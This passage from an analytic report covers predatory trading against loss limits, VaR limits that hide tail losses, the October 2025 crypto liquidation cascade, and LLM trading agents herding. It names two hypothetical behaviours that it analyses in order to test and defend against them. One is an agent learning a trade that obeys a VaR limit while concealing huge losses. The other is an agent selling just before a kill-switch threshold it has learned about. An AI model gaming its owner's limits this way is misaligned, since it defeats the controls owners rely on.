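Here µ is the asset's expected final value, S the total number of shares, X the number that large traders hold, and λ the price change per share. In the numerical example, µ is $140, S is 40 and λ is $1. Two large traders hold eight shares each, so the price is $116. One of them then has to sell all its shares.

The other trader, the predator, sells its own eight shares at the same time. Together they push the price down to $100. The predator then buys ten shares, the most it can hold, and the price recovers to $110. If the predator had waited for the sale to finish before buying, the forced seller would have received $896. It receives $864 instead, and the $32 difference is the predator's profit.

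A predator can also cause the forced sale. In one version of the model, a trader has to sell everything once its wealth falls to a threshold. Suppose an agent holds the eight shares, worth $928, and must sell them all once it has lost $48, which happens when the price falls to $110. An adversary that knows this can act as follows.

| Step | Price | Adversary's cash | Agent's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
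| Adversary sells 6 shares | $116 → $110 | +$678 | None, but the loss limit triggers |
| Both sell 2 shares | $110 → $106 | +$216 | +$216 |
| Agent sells its other 6 | $106 → $100 | None | +$618 |
| Adversary buys back 8 | $100 → $108 | −$832 | None |

The agent receives $834 and so loses $94, almost twice its limit. The adversary makes $62 and has its eight shares back. Without the loss limit, the adversary would have sold six shares and bought them back at the same average price, for no profit.

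Competition among predators reduces the damage. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, a third of the large traders must sell, and the group can hold the same total number of shares in each example. The price falls $3.33 below its later level with three large traders, $0.83 with nine and $0.26 with 27. If the traders who don't have to sell can hold enough additional shares, they compete to buy at once, and the seller benefits from announcing the sale.

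The real-world evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as press reports that banks sold the same assets as the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Changes to the S&P 500 provide a more systematic test, because index funds have to trade the affected shares and other traders know it. Since 1989, the index's publisher has announced changes about a week ahead. Research that Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite found that the price of a newly added share jumps on the announcement, keeps rising until the share joins the index, then partly falls back. They accept that ordinary buying pressure may explain some of this pattern.

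Triggering somebody else's limit takes capital and involves risk. If selling $1 million of a stock lowers its price by 1%, an adversary has to sell about $5 million to trigger a 5% loss limit. If bargain hunters start buying after a 3% fall, the limit never triggers, and the adversary may have to buy back at a loss. An adversary is therefore unlikely to target a single retail agent in a heavily traded stock, but a thousand agents with the same default limit are a much better target.

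### When a limit hides the worst losses

An agent can also obey a limit by moving its losses into cases that the limit ignores. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that an account exceeds only in a stated fraction of cases. With a 5% VaR limit of $10,000, for example, the account may lose more than $10,000 on at most 5% of days.

Suppose an agent sells 100 contracts for $50 each, and each contract pays the buyer $1,000 if the market falls sharply, which happens on 4% of days. The agent gains $5,000 on 96 days out of 100 and loses $95,000 on the other four. The trade satisfies the VaR limit because it loses money on only 4% of days. The 5% CVaR, the average loss on the worst five days in 100, is (4 × $95,000 − $5,000) ÷ 5 = $75,000, so a CVaR limit of $10,000 would forbid the trade. An agent could learn this trade without anyone intending it if its training penalised the number of large losses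 but not their size.

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, proved that something similar is the *best* strategy for a risk-averse investor under a VaR limit. Their investor may end below a wealth floor with probability α at most. The optimal plan divides the possible outcomes into three groups:

- In good outcomes, the investor behaves as if there were no limit, but has slightly less money.
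- In moderately bad outcomes, the investor buys just enough protection to end exactly at the floor.
- In the worst outcomes, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor buys no protection.

Protection costs most in the worst outcomes, and under the limit, ending one dollar below the floor counts the same as ruin. The investor therefore protects only against the outcomes that are cheaper to cover, which leaves less wealth in all the others. This makes losses in the worst outcomes *larger* than they would be without a limit.

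Basak and Shapiro's alternative limits the average amount by which wealth falls below the floor, weighted by the cost of protection in each outcome. Every extra dollar of loss then uses up some of the limit, so the investor buys partial protection even in the worst outcomes and loses less there than with no limit. CVaR also counts the size of a loss, but it averages over a fixed fraction of the worst cases instead of everything below a fixed floor.

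In many of the paper's realistic scenarios, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the alternative limit. Compared with having no limit, however, the VaR limit increased those losses by only 1% to 10%. In this model, then, the main problem with a VaR limit is that it doesn't protect the owner in the worst outcomes.

A monitor should also look for a change in behaviour when the account is near the floor. In the model, if the measurement date is also approaching, the investor may hold more stock than one with no limit, hoping to finish above the floor.

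Later work qualifies the result. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the risk of sudden price jumps leads the investor to protect more fully against losses, which eases the problem. Basak and Shapiro also concluded that VaR limits make falling markets more volatile, but Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that such limits tend to reduce volatility, with some exceptions.

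Replacing VaR with CVaR only partly solves this problem. A bet that loses $1 million on one day in 1,000 adds only about $20,000 to the 5% CVaR. The owner should also cap the loss in specific scenarios, such as an overnight fall of 20%, however unlikely they seem.

### October 2025: many accounts with similar thresholds

Crypto exchanges offer perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let customers take positions much larger than their deposits. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a customer who deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of exposure. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange might close the position after a fall of 9%. The exchange is enforcing a hard loss limit, and many accounts have similar ones.

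On 10 October 2025, an unexpected announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports pushed prices down. Within a few hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). Each forced sale lowered the price and brought other accounts closer to their thresholds. According to the data firm CoinGlass, the true total may have been $30 billion to $40 billion, and 85% to 90% of the closed positions were bets on rising prices (*Crypto liquidations surpass $150 billion in 2025, CoinGlass reports*).

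If forced sales don't raise enough to cover the losses, an exchange can, as a last resort, close other customers' profitable positions, which is called autodeleveraging. Hyperliquid, one of the larger exchanges, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that this cost profitable traders $45.0 million to $51.7 million more than was necessary.

An agent can lose one side of a hedge in this way. Suppose it owns a thinly traded coin and has bet against Bitcoin to offset a general fall in prices. If the exchange closes the profitable Bitcoin bet, the agent still owns the other coin, now unhedged. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows that several thinly traded coins on Hyperliquid fell by more than 50% that day, while the largest coins fell by roughly 10% to 20%.

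Monitors would have had little warning. Garcia Seuma tested common early-warning signals on seven crypto crashes. Price movements became more persistent before five of them, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news, including this one. The balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable before all six crashes with data, but this signal was too weak to predict any single crash reliably.

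*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), which draws on Hyperliquid's record of every forced trade, describes the forced sales in the crash as subcritical branching, meaning that each one set off fewer than one more on average. Without fresh shocks, the chain would eventually have died out. Such a chain can still cause a large crash. If each sale sets off n others on average, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − n) times the original sales, which is double for n = 0.5 and ten times for n = 0.9.

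*October’s crash shows crypto has come of age*, by an executive of the trading-venue operator LMAX, argues that the market largely withstood the crash because the damage stayed local. LMAX has an interest in that conclusion, but the crash did not cause a wider breakdown like the one in 2022. The exchanges' ordinary rules triggered the forced sales, so October 2025 is evidence about shared thresholds, not AI agents.

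### Will LLM agents sell together?

Agents can sell together even if their limits differ. One possible cause is herding, which Lee (2026) defines as ignoring private information to follow the market. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports preliminary experiments that repeated classic tests of herding with language models. The models herded less than people had in similar experiments.

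This is encouraging, but agents can act alike without copying one another. Agents built on the same model may reach the same conclusion separately. The fake reports made some models sell in nearly every run, which shows how uniform those conclusions can be. Lee lists this dependence on similar models as a separate cause of correlated trading.

BIS's *Project Logos*, the simulation with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, aims to study these effects directly. It will compare LLM agents that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules and observe how each interprets information, allocates money and responds to constraints over time. It also aims to identify which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to its poster, the project also aims to examine how agents amplify stress and explore ways to change their behaviour.

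The project's page listed it as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Breeden told Parliament in an April letter that the tests would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse. Builders would benefit most from learning how LLM agents trade as they approach a limit, which the experiments on herding do not measure.

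Agents that depend on the same service can also *stop* trading together. *AIDA* (2026) compared crypto activity during outages of AI services with activity at similar times. During outages, fewer traders carried out liquidations (the forced closing of borrowers' positions), and each carried out fewer. This may mean some of these traders rely on AI services. However, liquidations also depend on price falls, so market conditions could explain part of the difference. If the link is real, an outage during a crash could remove buyers just as forced sales begin.

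### The rush before a trading halt

A trading halt is a limit on the whole market, and it can change behaviour before it starts. Someone who plans to sell this afternoon and expects trading to stop in five minutes has a reason to sell now. If many people do this, their sales bring the halt closer.

China provided an example in January 2016. Under new rules, a 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the market reached both thresholds. On 7 January, it reached the first within 15 minutes of opening and the second within a few minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rules that evening.

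The speed of those final falls fits a rush to sell, but two days are too few to prove it, because bad news and ordinary panic could have had the same effect. The two thresholds were also unusually close together, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the second.

The flash crash is evidence for the opposite effect. At 2:45, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover almost immediately. Few people could have anticipated such a short pause, and it did not keep anyone from exiting a position for the rest of the day.

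Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model also supports halts, but a halt doesn't always help the forced seller. In the model, everybody submits orders during the halt, and all the orders trade at a single price. In the example with two traders, the price then falls to $108 instead of $100, but the forced seller still receives $864 for all eight shares, the same as without the halt.

An owner's controls can create the same rush. If an agent learns in training that a kill switch will freeze its positions after a 5% loss, it may sell everything at 4.9%. Testers can check for this by moving the threshold to 7% and seeing whether the agent then sells just before 7%.

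### Remedies and their costs

**Volume targets can include a price condition.** For example, a program that sells a percentage of trading volume can pause once the price has fallen 2% in ten minutes. The pause may leave the sale unfinished. If a stock falls from $20 to $19.60 and the program pauses with 30,000 shares unsold, a further fall to $18 by the end of the day costs the owner another $1.60 a share, or $48,000. Waiting would have helped in the flash crash because prices recovered, but an owner cannot know in advance whether they will.

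**Varying the triggers can limit the fall.** Suppose ten agents each hold $10 million of the same stock, and each agent's sale lowers the price by one percentage point. The table compares the total fall if all ten sell at a 5% loss with the fall if their thresholds are spaced two points apart, from 5% to 23%.

| Initial fall | Same threshold | Thresholds two points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 6% |
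| 10% | 20% | 16% |

The chain stops when a sale moves the price by less than the distance to the next threshold. With thresholds only one point apart, the 5% fall would still trigger all ten sales. But wider spacing means some agents must accept larger losses, up to 23% here.

An owner with a single agent can have the gate choose a secret loss limit each day, say between 4% and 6%. On a $1 million account, a 6% limit allows a loss $10,000 larger than a fixed 5% limit would, and a 4% limit will needlessly stop the agent more often. Brunnermeier and Pedersen recommend keeping risk rules confidential and flexible. For an agent, only the gate or the owner may adjust those rules.

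**Keeping spare capital can prevent an adversary from triggering the loss limit.** In the example with the $48 limit, suppose the agent holds four shares instead of eight. The price starts at $112, and the adversary can lower it by only $8, even by selling everything it has. The agent then loses $32, which doesn't trigger the limit. But the agent's expected gain from holding the shares to the end falls from $192 to $112.

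This cost discourages traders from keeping enough in reserve. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model with three large traders and a 10% chance that one gets into trouble, each invests about 97% of its capacity if positions remain secret. To prevent predatory trading entirely, they would have to invest less than half. Exchanges can force traders to hold more in reserve. After October 2025, some crypto venues lowered maximum leverage and gave customers less credit for their collateral, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025).

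Instead of selling everything at a 5% loss, an agent can sell a fifth of its original position at each of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. Each sale is smaller, so an adversary gains less by triggering any one of them. However, gradual selling can lose money when the price dips briefly and recovers. With a $1 million position, a 4% dip that soon reverses costs the agent about $14,000 from its sales at 3% and 4%, while a single 5% limit would have sold nothing. The reductions need to start before the agent is in trouble, because once other traders know it has to sell, a delay gives them time to sell first.

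To measure how much a limit loses when other traders know it, the owner can simulate the same days in three versions: without the limit, with a limit nobody else knows, and with a limit every other trader knows. Suppose the average loss on the worst 5% of days is $40,000 without the limit, $12,000 with the secret limit and $25,000 with the known one. The limit is still worth having, but the average loss on those days is $13,000 higher when others know it, so the owner should consider a secret or varying threshold. If the loss with the known limit were $50,000, then once others discovered the limit, it would be worse than having none.

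The simulation should also include many copies of the agent and run for several rounds, so that traders can react to one another's sales. Breeden describes the Bank of England's experience with multi-round exercises for financial firms. The main drawbacks are development time and the risk of false confidence. The result depends heavily on how much money the simulated predators and bargain hunters have, so the owner should repeat the test with few buyers as well as many.
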